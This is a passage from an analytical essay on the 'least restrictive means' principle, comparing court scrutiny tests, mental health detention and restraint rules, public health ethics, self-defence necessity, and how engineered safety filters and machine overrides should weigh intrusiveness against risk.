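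In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to check that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records, if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. A site that does not comply risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a minor gets in. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, in part because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters.

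In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had voted with the majority in *Ashcroft*, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that intermediate scrutiny applied because Texas was regulating children's access, which the Constitution does not protect, and the burden on adults was incidental. Texas therefore had to show that the law advanced an important interest and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The law could stand even if filters worked as well or better. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* says the decision may allow more laws of this kind.

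The majority distinguished *Ashcroft* because the earlier law worked as a ban, under which prosecutors could charge even a publisher who had checked ages. A site that checks ages does not break the Texas law. The majority also worried that strict scrutiny would threaten ordinary identity checks in shops. It said the Court had only once held that a law triggered and survived strict scrutiny under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, in a 2010 case about support for foreign terrorist organisations.

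Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought strict scrutiny would have worked well here. Adults who must identify themselves to a pornography site may fear that it will sell or leak their details, and some will stay away. She argued that the Texas law would survive unless a less restrictive measure protected children as well, in which case Texas should use that measure. Her argument is hard to answer in principle, because the least restrictive means test exists to prevent burdens on adults that add nothing to children's safety. The majority's best reply is a practical one, that judges have so rarely found strict scrutiny satisfied that Texas could not count on passing it even with a good law.

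Intermediate scrutiny still rules out some burdens. Texas conceded that it could not demand a sworn statement from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age, and the majority gave this as an example of a burden that would fail the test.

| Test | Aim required | What happens if a gentler means works as well |
|---|---|---|
| US strict scrutiny | Compelling | The law fails |
| US intermediate scrutiny | Important | The law can survive if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
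| US rational-basis review | Legitimate | The law can survive |
| German proportionality | Legitimate | The law fails if the alternative is clearly as effective |
| Canadian proportionality after *Edwards Books* | Pressing and substantial | The law fails unless it is within a range of reasonable choices |

### When a law restricts too little

Courts sometimes fault a government for not restricting enough. Coenen gives the example of a city that bans outdoor political rallies to keep its streets quiet. The city might be able to show that no milder ban would work, but it would still have to explain why it allows sports rallies, which may be just as loud. A ban on all rallies would restrict more people but might be easier to defend.

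Coenen finds two arguments behind such decisions. The first, about equality, is that the state did not need to discriminate if a broader law would serve its aim just as well without singling anyone out. The second, about sincerity, is that a city concerned about noise would act against the noisiest events, so tolerating them suggests that it really wants to suppress political speech. People could reasonably suspect a machine's designer in the same way. If a car maker said it capped speed for safety but lifted the cap for customers who paid a monthly fee, drivers would doubt that safety was the reason.

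The Supreme Court has used this reasoning several times. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) it struck down a ban on expression that aroused anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. States may ban "fighting words", but the city had banned only those on certain topics. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) it ruled against a town that strictly limited directional signs, supposedly to improve its appearance and road safety, but allowed any number of larger ideological signs. Justice William Rehnquist objected to an earlier ruling of this kind, *Carey v. Brown* (1980), because it rewarded states for restricting more speech.

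Courts often reject the argument that a law is invalid because it leaves similar conduct unregulated, since without limits that argument would make a government safe only if it banned everything. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), four justices accepted a ban on political campaigning at polling places even though it did not cover other kinds of solicitation. Nobody had shown that the other kinds led to election abuses, and the justices said a state need not regulate "problems that do not exist". The challengers in *Paxton* argued that children could find the same material through search engines and social media, which the Texas law mostly did not cover. The majority answered that under intermediate scrutiny a state need not address a whole problem at once.

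## The least restrictive option in medicine and public health

Courts usually apply the least restrictive means test to a law as a whole. A doctor or nurse has to find the least restrictive option for one patient, whose condition may change by the next morning. The rules for care therefore cover what to do about a restriction once it has started, which the courts' test barely addresses.

### The search for somewhere other than St Elizabeths

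In September 1962 a policeman in Washington found Catherine Lake, aged sixty, wandering about. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease associated with ageing, and a court committed her to St Elizabeths, a mental hospital with about 8,000 patients. A psychiatrist testified that she was no danger to others and would not hurt herself on purpose, but tended to wander off. She once left the hospital for about 32 hours, came back with a minor injury, and thought she had been away for only a few hours.

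Lake asked for her release. The trial judge refused, but said she could apply again if she could show that some other facility was available. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled five to four that she did not have to show this. The government had to help look for alternatives, because it could find out what the city offered and Lake could not. The majority relied on a new law that let judges order other treatment instead of hospitalization. It said that when the only danger is to the patient, a loss of liberty "should not go beyond what is necessary" to protect her.

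The majority suggested that Lake could carry an identity card so that the police could take her home, or that she could have visits from a nurse, attend day care or live with a foster family. It also told the trial court to make every effort to find something she might accept. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, replied that Lake had only asked for outright release, and that courts are not equipped to survey a city's social services. He called it "unmitigated folly" to let her out on the streets, with or without an identity tag.

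The search ended with Lake still in a closed ward at St Elizabeths, much as Burger might have expected. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), Judge Leonard Walsh of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Lake needed constant supervision, which ruled out the identity card, day care and every other part-time arrangement. One city institution could not take her because its residents were free to wander. A hospital staff member testified that public funds would not pay for a private nursing home with comparable supervision.

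A psychiatrist had said earlier that a nursing home would be acceptable, so Lake might have left the hospital if the city had run a secure nursing home or paid for a private one. The hospital's superintendent thought she would have been just as confined anywhere else. Either way, a search limited to existing options can end in a very restrictive one because nobody has paid for a less restrictive one. The appeals court had anticipated this problem, noting that the inquiry would reveal which facilities were missing. It left open whether the state could lawfully confine someone so completely mainly because she was poor.

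### Considering the gentler option, and choosing it

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions made in England and Wales for people who cannot make them for themselves. Under section 1(6), the decision-maker must first consider whether another option would serve the purpose just as well while restricting the person's rights and freedom less. Suppose a woman with dementia keeps leaving her house at night. A door alarm restricts her less than a lock, but if she lives beside a railway line and nobody could reach her in time, the alarm is not as effective.

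The least restrictive principle requires decision-makers to consider the gentler option, but not always to choose it. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe it as a principle they must always consider. Every decision must also be in the person's best interests, and the Medical Protection Society advises doctors that this may occasionally require a more restrictive option.

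The Act limits restriction more through its rules on who counts as lacking capacity. Doctors and carers must assume that a person can decide until someone shows otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. These rules resemble how a soft paternalist would treat Mill's walker at the damaged bridge.

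Mental health law can go further and impose treatment on people who understand it and refuse. The UK Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law on 18 December 2025, amends the 1983 Act that governs this in England and Wales. It makes "least restriction" one of four principles that the official code of practice must include, and defines it as minimising restrictions on liberty "so far as consistent with patient wellbeing and safety and public safety". Its new threshold for detention requires a risk of serious harm to the patient or someone else, and the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm must justify detaining the patient. Doctors who want to detain someone for treatment must also show that they cannot provide the necessary treatment without detention.

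The 2025 Act is more exact about medicines. Except in urgent cases, a doctor who wants to medicate a detained patient who competently refuses will need a "compelling reason" and a written certificate from a second, independently appointed doctor. A compelling reason exists only if no other appropriate treatment is available, or if the patient has not consented to any of the others. So if two drugs are appropriate and the patient will take one, the doctor cannot force the other on him, even if it would probably work a little better. The patient's consent determines which treatment is less restrictive, so nobody has to rank the drugs. The rule does not help a patient who refuses every treatment, although the doctor must still evaluate the alternatives and consider the patient's wishes.

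None of these provisions took effect when the Act became law. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists a few others that were due to start on 18 February 2026, mostly about tribunals, conditional discharge and prisoners. In February 2026, the same site's *MHA 2025 information update* reported that the new principles had no start date. According to the UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper*, ministers will first revise the code of practice and train staff, then bring in each part as staffing and money allow. *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, by Dalley, Woods and Crackett, expected in July 2026 that this would take ten years.

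The Act addresses the problem that kept Lake in hospital, at least for some patients. Once the relevant sections come into force, the bodies that pay for health care in England must try to ensure that people with autism or a learning disability can have their needs met without detention. These bodies decide which services exist, whereas a judge or doctor can only choose among existing ones.

### After the restriction begins

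American hospitals must follow much more detailed rules when they restrain a patient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* covers holding or strapping a patient down, using drugs that are not standard treatment to control behaviour, and shutting a patient alone in a room (seclusion). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2006) explains that these rules apply to every hospital that takes part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes.

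Staff may restrain or seclude a patient only to protect the immediate physical safety of the patient or others, and only after determining that less restrictive interventions would not work. They must then use "the least restrictive intervention that will be effective". These rules combine the two engineering meanings of "least", because staff must hold off while anything gentler would work and then use no more force than they need.

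A restraint that was the least restrictive option when staff applied it may no longer be needed an hour later, so most of the regulation concerns what staff must do next. A doctor or other practitioner responsible for the patient must order each restraint, and cannot leave a standing order for nurses to use when they see fit. Someone qualified must see a violent or self-destructive patient in person within an hour to check how the patient is reacting and whether the restraint should continue. Trained staff must then monitor the patient at intervals the hospital sets, or continually if the patient is both restrained and secluded.

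Orders for violent or self-destructive behaviour also run out quickly:

| Patient's age | Longest single order |
|---|---|
| 18 or over | 4 hours |
| 9 to 17 | 2 hours |
| Under 9 | 1 hour |

The hospital can renew a restraint order on the same terms for up to 24 hours in total, after which a practitioner must examine the patient before writing a new one. An adult could therefore spend six consecutive four-hour periods in restraint before the rules require that examination. Staff must still end the restraint at the earliest possible time, even if the order has not expired. The UN standard for emergency braking is looser because it allows, but does not require, the car to stop braking once the danger has passed.

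Staff must also record what the patient did, which gentler measures they tried, and why they continued the restraint. Someone else can then use the record to check whether the restraint was necessary. Hospitals must report most deaths in restraint to the federal agency by the end of the next business day.

These safeguards matter most when the first judgement was wrong. They limit how long a patient stays restrained after a nurse mistakes fear for violence, though they can't prevent the mistake. They are weaker for patients who are not violent, such as a confused man who keeps pulling out his drip, because each hospital sets its own policy on how often staff may renew restraint orders for these patients. Detention is reviewed more slowly than restraint. Under the 2025 Act, a detained adult with autism or a learning disability in England will usually have a first review meeting within 28 days,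 and then at least one a year.

### Five conditions for public health

Public health officials restrict whole populations, so they cannot assess each person separately. In 2002 James Childress and colleagues proposed five conditions for measures that infringe a moral consideration such as liberty, privacy or fairness. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, set them out as follows:

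1. Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: its probable benefits outweigh what it infringes.
3. Necessity: the measure is necessary to achieve the goal.
4. Least infringement: officials minimise what it infringes.
5. Public justification: officials explain the infringement to the people it affects and to the public.

The first four conditions look much like the courts' test, except that courts have a single step in place of Childress and colleagues' separate conditions of necessity and least infringement. Allen and Selgelid argue that the single step is the logical arrangement, because the two conditions are equivalent. Necessity must mean that no equally effective measure infringes less, which is also what least infringement means. It can't mean that a measure is the only way to reach the goal, because Childress and colleagues prefer paying tuberculosis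 patients to finish their treatment over detaining them if both work equally well, and in that case neither is the only way.

One could try to separate necessity from least infringement by saying that necessity requires the mildest kind of measure, such as a tax instead of a ban, and least infringement then requires the mildest degree of it. Allen and Selgelid give two objections. The first is that there is no sharp line between kinds of measure. A tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks would effectively ban them by raising the price of one to about $30,000.

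Their other objection is that a milder kind of measure can infringe more than a stricter one. Suppose a 20% tax on large sugary drinks prevents more obesity when limited to the poorest areas, where obesity is more common, and then works as well as a nationwide ban. The tax leaves people free to buy the drinks, but it puts the burden on those who can least afford it. The ban treats everyone alike, so it may infringe less overall. The figures are invented, and someone who counted only liberty, and not fairness, would still choose the tax. Still, the example is a good reason not to rank restrictions by type alone, which is how the Nuffield Council on Bioethics ranks them in its "intervention ladder".

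Allen and Selgelid also limit the rule to choosing among interventions that serve the same specific goal. In an epidemic, quarantine slows the spread and extra medicine helps people who are already sick. If officials could use only the least infringing way to "protect public health", they might have to give up one of the two, although people would be better off with both. Officials should therefore use the rule to compare ways of slowing the spread and, separately, ways of treating the sick.

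This helps with part of the problem Justice Breyer raised in *Ashcroft*, where he wanted to compare filters alone with filters and age checks together. Both measures had the same specific goal, keeping children away from the material, and Allen and Selgelid think a second measure adds nothing when both aim at exactly the same result. That seems true only if the first one works perfectly. The better answer is that the rule compares only equally effective options, and filters and age checks together may protect more children than either alone because each misses some cases.

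### A presumption, or one consideration among several

The rule also needs a default for when nobody knows whether the gentler measure would work as well. Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever favours coercion, but officials need only a good-faith belief, backed by reasons, that coercion is necessary, and often don't have to try the alternatives first. Giubilini (2019), in *Vaccination Policies and the Principle of Least Restrictive Alternative*, says mental health law is stricter, citing the widely accepted view that less intrusive procedures must first have proved ineffective.

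Allen and Selgelid doubt that either side should carry the burden of proof. They discuss a dispute over banning trans fats. David Resnik argued that education and labelling might work as well as a ban, and James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would probably die while officials waited to find out. A delay needs justifying too, and anyone who says a gentler measure would work as well should offer some evidence. Allen and Selgelid suggest replacing the pass-or-fail conditions with a scale, so that a measure is more or less acceptable depending on how well it meets each condition and how confident officials are about that. This could suit a health ministry with months to decide, but a nurse on a night shift probably needs a firmer rule. A scale could also allow a very harsh restriction if it were effective enough.

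The same disagreement has come up over antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that drugs no longer kill. Tess Johnson and William Matlock defended "One Health" policies, which act on medicine, farming and the environment together, but accepted an initial presumption in favour of the least restrictive policy. Fumagalli (2024) rejects that presumption in *Antimicrobial Resistance, One Health Interventions and the Least Restrictive Alternative Principle*. If it means that supporters of the more restrictive policy need stronger evidence, it works like the presumption of innocence. Criminal courts require stronger evidence from the prosecution because punishing an innocent person is normally worse than letting a guilty one go. Fumagalli sees no comparable reason to think that protecting freedom always matters more than protecting people from resistant infections.

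The presumption might instead mean only that officials should choose the less restrictive policy when everything else is equal. But they should also choose the more effective or fairer policy when everything else is equal, so Fumagalli thinks it is misleading to single out restrictiveness rather than treat it as one of several considerations to weigh.

Fumagalli also disputes that a policy is more restrictive because it affects more people. Making everyone wear a mask on public transport restricts far more people than forcibly isolating a few infected patients, yet isolation seems more restrictive because of what it does to each patient. Giubilini agrees up to a point, but gives a case where the number of people affected should matter more. If the severity of a restriction is scored from 0 to 100, restricting one person at 50 seems better than restricting a million people at 49.

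Saghai (2014), in *Radically questioning the principle of the least restrictive alternative*, would keep a strong version of the principle but apply it only to fundamental liberties, such as freedom of movement. He says most public health ethicists prefer the less restrictive of two measures only if the two are equal in every other morally relevant way, which real policies almost never are. He also objects that these ethicists have extended a rule of American constitutional law beyond the fundamental liberties it was meant to protect. Saghai does not count selling soft drinks in extra-large cups as a fundamental liberty, so he thinks a government that limits cup sizes should not have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work.

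The rule favours the less restrictive of two policies only if they are "equal in every other way", and it is also unclear what that phrase covers. Nir Eyal described a hospital that lets patients opt out of treatment by trainees if they insist, which leaves them free to refuse but embarrasses many into silence. A lottery would restrict patients more but spare them the embarrassment. Saghai treats the embarrassment as a further difference between the two policies, so the rule does not apply. Eyal (2015) replies in *Nudge, embarrassment, and restriction* that the opt-out itself causes the embarrassment, and that an "other things being equal" clause usually covers only factors independent of the policy. If Eyal is right, the rule does favour the opt-out, and the embarrassment counts against the rule itself.

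The presumption is easier to defend in Catherine Lake's case than in antibiotic policy. Lake was the main person at risk, she stood to lose nearly all her freedom of movement, and she had no way to gather evidence about the alternatives. When a government limits antibiotics, it restricts some patients to protect others, who may die if it waits for proof.

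## How the engineering and legal rules differ, and what to do when the gentler means works less well

Suppose cars keep leaving the road at a sharp bend. An engineer could fit cars with a safety filter that slows any driver taking the bend too fast. A council could lower the speed limit instead, and a driver could challenge the new limit in court. The filter and the court would both apply a rule to restrict people as little as possible, but would protect different things.

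The filter protects the nominal action regardless of its purpose, so taking 10 km/h off an ambulance's speed counts as the same correction as taking 10 km/h off a joyrider's. Courts protect rights, some more strongly than others. Taking a bend at 70 km/h is not a fundamental right, so an American court would probably apply rational-basis review and not consider whether a gentler measure was available. The filter therefore protects trivial choices more than the court does, and it may protect important ones less.

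The two also search different alternatives. The filter considers every speed and steering angle the car can manage at that moment, and calculates which permitted one is closest to the driver's. It can only choose among options its designer has already built, so it can't consider putting up a crash barrier. A court can compare different kinds of measures, but usually only those that someone has proposed. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, thinks both sides should bring their best alternatives, and that the court should question any claim that one of them isn't feasible. In *S v Williams* (1995), for example, South Africa defended whipping young offenders partly by arguing that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The Constitutional Court struck the punishment down, pointed to community service and supervision, and said that resources should be made available.

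A court may also stop looking once it finds one less restrictive measure that works, whereas a minimal-deviation filter calculates the least restrictive one. Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen examine this difference in European data protection law in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025). Their research group, LSTS, explains in *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen* that organisations relying on "legitimate interests" to process personal data face a test of less intrusive means, while the separate duty of data minimisation requires the least intrusive means.

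A filter checks whether to intervene many times a second and stops correcting when the danger passes, whereas a court decides once, often years after the legislature acted, and its ruling may stand for decades. Judges have time to hear evidence and must give the losing side written reasons. The filter's designer makes the main judgements in advance, such as what counts as harm, and nobody reviews how they apply to a particular driver at a particular bend. This lack of review seems acceptable for a half-second correction, which leaves no time for a hearing. It is harder to accept for the designer's choice of what to prevent, which determines most of what the filter does and which the designer has months to explain.

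### A limit without degrees

The judges in *Ashcroft* disagreed about whether the gentler measure worked as well. That question doesn't arise for a filter. In *FAITH*'s (2026) formula for a minimal-deviation filter, each action either meets the safety condition or fails it. Most existing filters have this all-or-nothing logic, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies it to generative AI, with a fallback policy that takes over once a safety score falls to zero.

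The filter that allowed a vehicle 2 m/s at 4 metres from a wall treats 2 m/s and 0.5 m/s as equally safe at that distance, so a driver who wants 3 m/s always gets 2 m/s. If the filter's model is exactly right, the two speeds are equally safe, because neither leads to a collision. If the brakes are worn or the distance reading is off, 0.5 m/s is safer. The faster speed then counts as "equally effective" only because of where the designer set the safety limit.

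A filter also has no equivalent of the courts' final weighing. Bilchitz discusses legal scholar Dieter Grimm's example of a law that lets police shoot someone dead if that is the only way to protect property. The aim is lawful, shooting achieves it, and nothing gentler would, so courts can reject the law only at the final weighing.

Suppose a designer programs a car never to touch a traffic cone, and full emergency braking is the only way to miss one. The car will brake fully, even though hitting the cone would do little harm. The filter uses the size of the correction to choose among permitted actions, but never weighs it against the harm of breaching the condition. The designer can do that weighing beforehand and leave cones out of the condition, but he then has to anticipate every trivial breach, while a judge only has to assess the one that happened.

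### When the gentler option is slightly less effective

Self-defence is a simple example of the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests* groups it with constitutional law because in both, an act may count as necessary only if there is no "comparatively effective" alternative.

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) imagines a defender who can save his life either by shooting his attacker dead or by disarming her, which would break a rib. If both were equally likely to work, he would have to disarm her. But suppose shooting has a 90% chance of success and disarming only 50%. A rule that only minimised harm to the attacker would still require him to disarm her, even if disarming had a 10% chance. That ignores the defender's interests, so the rule has to take effectiveness into account somehow.

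One approach is to rule out the gentler option unless it works at least as well as the harsher one. Suppose disarming an attacker has an 85% chance of working and killing her has a 90% chance. Under this rule, the defender may kill her for the extra five percentage points. Lazar finds this implausible, even though an attacker's interests count for less than her victim's. The objection is stronger for AI overrides, since most people an AI overrides haven't attacked anyone.

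Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, however, defends strict equality. He holds that an alternative must achieve the aim to the same degree and at no extra cost. The court applied a similar test in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the route of Israel's separation barrier. Other routes would have harmed Palestinian villagers less, but the court accepted the army's view that they gave Israelis less security. The army's route therefore passed the necessity test, but the court rejected it at the final weighing.

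Courts don't always apply the test so strictly. The German ruling on puffed-rice sweets treated labels as no less effective than a ban, but as Bilchitz points out, a ban is bound to work better, since some people don't read labels. Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, approves of the decision, and in his *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* the two means only have to be "broadly speaking, equally suitable". Bilchitz worries that if nobody specifies how broadly, courts can be strict when they want to save a law and relaxed when they want to strike it down.

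The looser wording also weakens Alexy's justification for the test, which is that it improves one side's position without worsening the other's. That is true when two measures are exactly equally effective. But if labels protect slightly fewer shoppers than a ban, choosing labels gives manufacturers more freedom and leaves some shoppers worse off, and the court has to decide whether the gain justifies the harm.

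Requiring the gentler means to work equally well does less damage when a proper weighing follows. In *Proportionality*, Möller (2012) discusses *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom*, in which the British army had dismissed gay soldiers with the stated aim of avoiding tensions that would lower morale. A code of conduct would have restricted the soldiers much less but would probably not have prevented tension as completely. Möller notes that Canadian courts tend to deal with such cases at the necessity step and German courts at the final weighing. He prefers the German approach because it is clearer, but thinks it matters more that courts compare all the policies with one another. In his view, a court should ask whether dismissal is proportionate given that a code would solve part of the problem, rather than compare dismissal only with doing nothing. According to Strasbourg Observers (2013),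 the European Court of Human Rights usually treats a less intrusive measure as one element in the balance.

### Setting a limit on risk

Another rule is to choose the gentlest option that is effective enough. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), Canada's Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that an alternative need only achieve the government's aim "in a real and substantial manner". Allen and Selgelid describe a similar rule by Nancy Kass for public health, which is to choose the measure that poses fewer risks to liberty, privacy and justice unless it significantly reduces the benefits.

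Engineers can define numerically how much protection is enough. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) presents a filter with adjustable risk aversion and derives a probability that the system will violate its safety condition. A designer can set a limit on that probability in advance, test whether the machine stays within it, and tell people what it is.

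A fixed limit can rule out a much gentler option over a tiny difference in risk. If the limit is 0.5%, an option that leaves a 0.49% risk passes and one that leaves 0.51% fails. Lazar considers relaxing "equal or better" to "similar or better" and concludes that this only moves the problem to a new cutoff. A limit also doesn't determine which option to choose when every option exceeds it. *FAITH* identifies the same gap in filters, whose formula does not define a least harmful action when none meets the condition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, therefore requires a fallback for when the calculation fails.

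### Weighing the difference

Lazar proposes comparing the options in pairs. A defensive harm is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra protection justifies the extra harm. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and prevents 10, while another inflicts 15 and prevents 14. The second inflicts five more units to prevent four more, so it is unnecessary even though it is more effective.

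Options should be compared by the difference between benefit and cost, not by their ratio. Allen and Selgelid imagine an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit for 1 of cost, and a quarantine that produces 20 for 10. Education has a much better ratio, but quarantine adds 10 units of benefit for 9 more of cost. If the units are comparable, quarantine is slightly better overall.

Doing nothing is usually one of the alternatives, so Lazar's test normally includes proportionality in the strict sense. A harm that isn't worth inflicting at all will fail the test when the defender compares it with doing nothing. That comparison is missing in the example of the car that brakes for a cone.

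Lazar judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable person in the defender's position would have. Suppose a defender shoots his attacker when pressing a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier between them. If he had no way of knowing about the button, shooting her was still necessary. Designers should benefit less from this allowance for ignorance, because a car maker has years to find out whether a gentler correction would work and could reasonably know much more than a defender with seconds to think.

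### One case under the three rules

Suppose a crane operator is about to swing a load close to some workers. An override can block the movement, modify it by slowing the crane and raising the load, or only warn the operator. Warning is not strictly an override, but it belongs in the comparison because it is the gentlest alternative. Give each response an intrusion score and an estimate of the risk it leaves. The total cost is then:

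total = intrusion + (remaining risk × harm)

where the harm is how bad an accident would be, measured in the same units as intrusion.

| Response | Remaining risk | Intrusion | Total if harm is 100 | Total if harm is 1,000 | Total if harm is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.1% | 10 | 10.1 | 11 | 20 |
| Modify | 0.2% | 3 | 3.2 | 5 | 23 |
| Warn | 2% | 1 | 3 | 21 | 201 |

Strict equality requires blocking, because neither gentler response leaves a risk as low as 0.1%. A limit of 0.5% leads to modifying, the gentlest response that meets it. Both rules give the same result whether the accident would cause a bruise or a death. Weighing takes severity into account, and leads to warning if the harm is below about 111 units, modifying if it is between 111 and 7,000, and blocking if it is above 7,000.

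Weighing can also favour leaving the operator alone. Suppose the risk without any intervention is 4% and the harm is only 20 units, perhaps for a scratched crate. The expected loss is then 0.8 units for doing nothing, 1.4 for warning and 3.04 for modifying. The 0.5% limit would still require modifying.

Choosing the lowest total is stricter than Lazar's test. At 1,000 units, Lazar's test rules out blocking but permits either modifying or warning, because a defender may choose to spare his attacker and accept more risk himself. That makes sense when the risk is his own, but a crane designer who chose the warning would be exposing the workers to more risk, so the lowest total seems the better rule here.

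The choice between blocking and modifying depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. By ordinary statistical standards, distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk takes roughly 23,000 trials of each response. Under strict equality, whoever must prove the two equal or unequal will therefore often lose for lack of data.

### Where the numbers come from

One objection is that these numbers are made up. Nobody can measure whether blocking a crane is ten times as intrusive as warning its operator, or whether an injury is worth 1,000 such units. Lazar concedes that real cases never offer such precision and uses numbers only to illustrate. The engineering paper *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) likewise describes one of its equations as a utility model, "not a legal or ethical necessity test". Bilchitz argues more broadly that optimising rights is only a metaphor, whereas everyone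 knows what it means to optimise profit.

But the other rules also imply a value for the harm. On the scores above, a designer whose limit selects modifying treats the harm as worth between 111 and 7,000 units, while one who insists on strict equality treats it as worth more than 7,000. If modifying left a risk of 0.1001%, strict equality would still choose blocking, which makes sense only if the harm is worth more than 7 million.

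This reply relies on the intrusion scores, which are also invented, whereas a limit has the advantage of needing only a ranking of the responses from gentle to harsh. But a designer who sets the limit at 0.5% has still judged that reducing the risk from 2% to 0.2% justifies modifying the operator's action, and that reducing it further to 0.1% does not justify blocking it. Someone should have to defend that judgement, and others can challenge it more easily if the designer has stated it.

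Rough numbers may be enough for this. Alexy grades interferences as light, moderate or serious, scores them 1, 2 and 4, and divides the score on one side by the score on the other. His example is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It considered the first insult at most moderate in its satirical context, so on Alexy's scale free expression outweighed it by 4 to 2. The second insult was serious, so the scores tied at 4 to 4, and the court let that part of the judgment stand. For Alexy, the numbers stand for claims such as "this interference is serious", which people still have to argue for.

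A deeper objection is that some things should not be weighed at all. Möller notes that a state may not kill a randomly chosen person to save five others with his organs. He concludes that "balancing" in law can mean moral reasoning of any kind, not only adding up gains and losses. A designer who weighs risk against intrusion therefore also needs some fixed limits on what an override may do to anyone, no matter how much risk it would prevent.

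A crane controller must act too quickly for anyone to debate the ethics of each case, but its designer can do the weighing beforehand and set a different risk limit for each severity of harm. In the example, limits of 3%, 0.5% and 0.1% for harms of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units would lead to the same responses as weighing does. The designer would have to recalculate the limits whenever a new response became available, since a gentler way of stopping the load could change which risks are worth accepting.

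## How to measure intrusiveness

The crane designer in the last section could compare blocking, modifying and warning only because each had an invented intrusion score. A real designer has to measure intrusiveness. He could measure how far an override changes the person's action, how often it acts, how long it lasts, how many options it removes, how much those options were worth, or how much control people feel they have lost. Which of two overrides is less intrusive often depends on the measure. In the largest experiment comparing the two main filter designs, different measures gave different answers for the same ten minutes of driving.

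### The size of the correction

Minimal-deviation filters measure the size of an intervention as the distance between the nominal action and the applied one. If the only control is speed, this is the difference between the two speeds. Most machines have several controls, so someone has to decide how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another.

Suppose a car will hit a parked van unless it corrects the driver, and any mix of extra steering and extra braking will do, provided the two add up to 1 on some common scale. A minimal-deviation filter picks the mix that minimises:

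(steering weight × steering²) + (braking weight × braking²).

With equal weights, the answer is 0.5 of steering and 0.5 of braking. If the designer weights braking four times as heavily as steering, perhaps because a car behind might hit this one, the answer becomes 0.8 of steering and 0.2 of braking.

| Correction | Size with equal weights | Size with braking weighted four times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 steering, 0.5 braking | 0.5 | 1.25 |
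| 0.8 steering, 0.2 braking | 0.68 | 0.8 |

Both mixes avoid the van, but each is the smallest possible correction under only one of the two sets of weights. A designer can also change the weights by accident. Switching to a braking unit half as large would double every braking figure and quadruple its square, which has the same effect as putting a weight of four on braking.

Squaring the corrections also affects which mix the filter chooses. If the filter added the two corrections with equal weights instead, every mix would have the same total of 1. If it weighted braking four times as heavily as steering, it would use only steering.

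Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, include a weight for each control in their formula and then set all the weights equal. Equal weights are a natural choice for their experiment, where the two controls push a dot sideways and up or down a screen, but a less obvious one for a car. In their racing study, Oh and colleagues put steering, throttle and brake each on a scale from −1 to 1 and count them equally. Swinging the wheel from one side to the other therefore counts the same as going from no brake to full brake, though nothing about driving makes those two changes equally intrusive.

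Measuring intrusiveness by the size of a correction also ignores the correction's effects. A slight turn of the wheel does almost nothing at parking speed but can put a car in another lane on a motorway. The measure also treats the nominal action as what the driver wants, which is wrong when he hasn't seen the danger. Full braking for an unseen child is a very large correction, but most drivers would say afterwards that it didn't go against what they wanted.

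### How often and for how long

To measure how often a filter intervenes, a designer needs a rule for when one intervention ends and the next begins. If a filter chatters, taking control for a tenth of a second ten times in a row, it intervenes ten times for a total of one second. A single smooth correction lasting one second takes the same total time but counts as one intervention. The driver would probably prefer the smooth correction, so here the count seems a better guide than total time.

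Duration matters more in hospitals, where restrictions last for hours. Georgieva, Mulder and Whittington (*Evaluation of behavioral changes and subjective distress*, 2012) followed patients on an acute psychiatric ward in the Netherlands. Seclusion lasted 21 hours on average when used alone, 31 hours when staff also gave medication, and 65 hours when they also used mechanical restraint, such as belts. The 65-hour average comes from only 11 patients, whose times varied widely.

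Measuring intrusiveness by how long an intervention lasts works less well for medication, because an injection takes seconds but the drug goes on affecting the patient. A car designer must also choose whether to time the intervention or its effects. One second of automatic braking might make a driver miss a chance to overtake and leave him behind a lorry for ten minutes.

Frequency and duration don't measure how large a change the override makes while it acts. A filter that reduced a driver's speed by 1 km/h for a whole journey would score as badly on duration as one that drove the car throughout.

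### Counting the options removed

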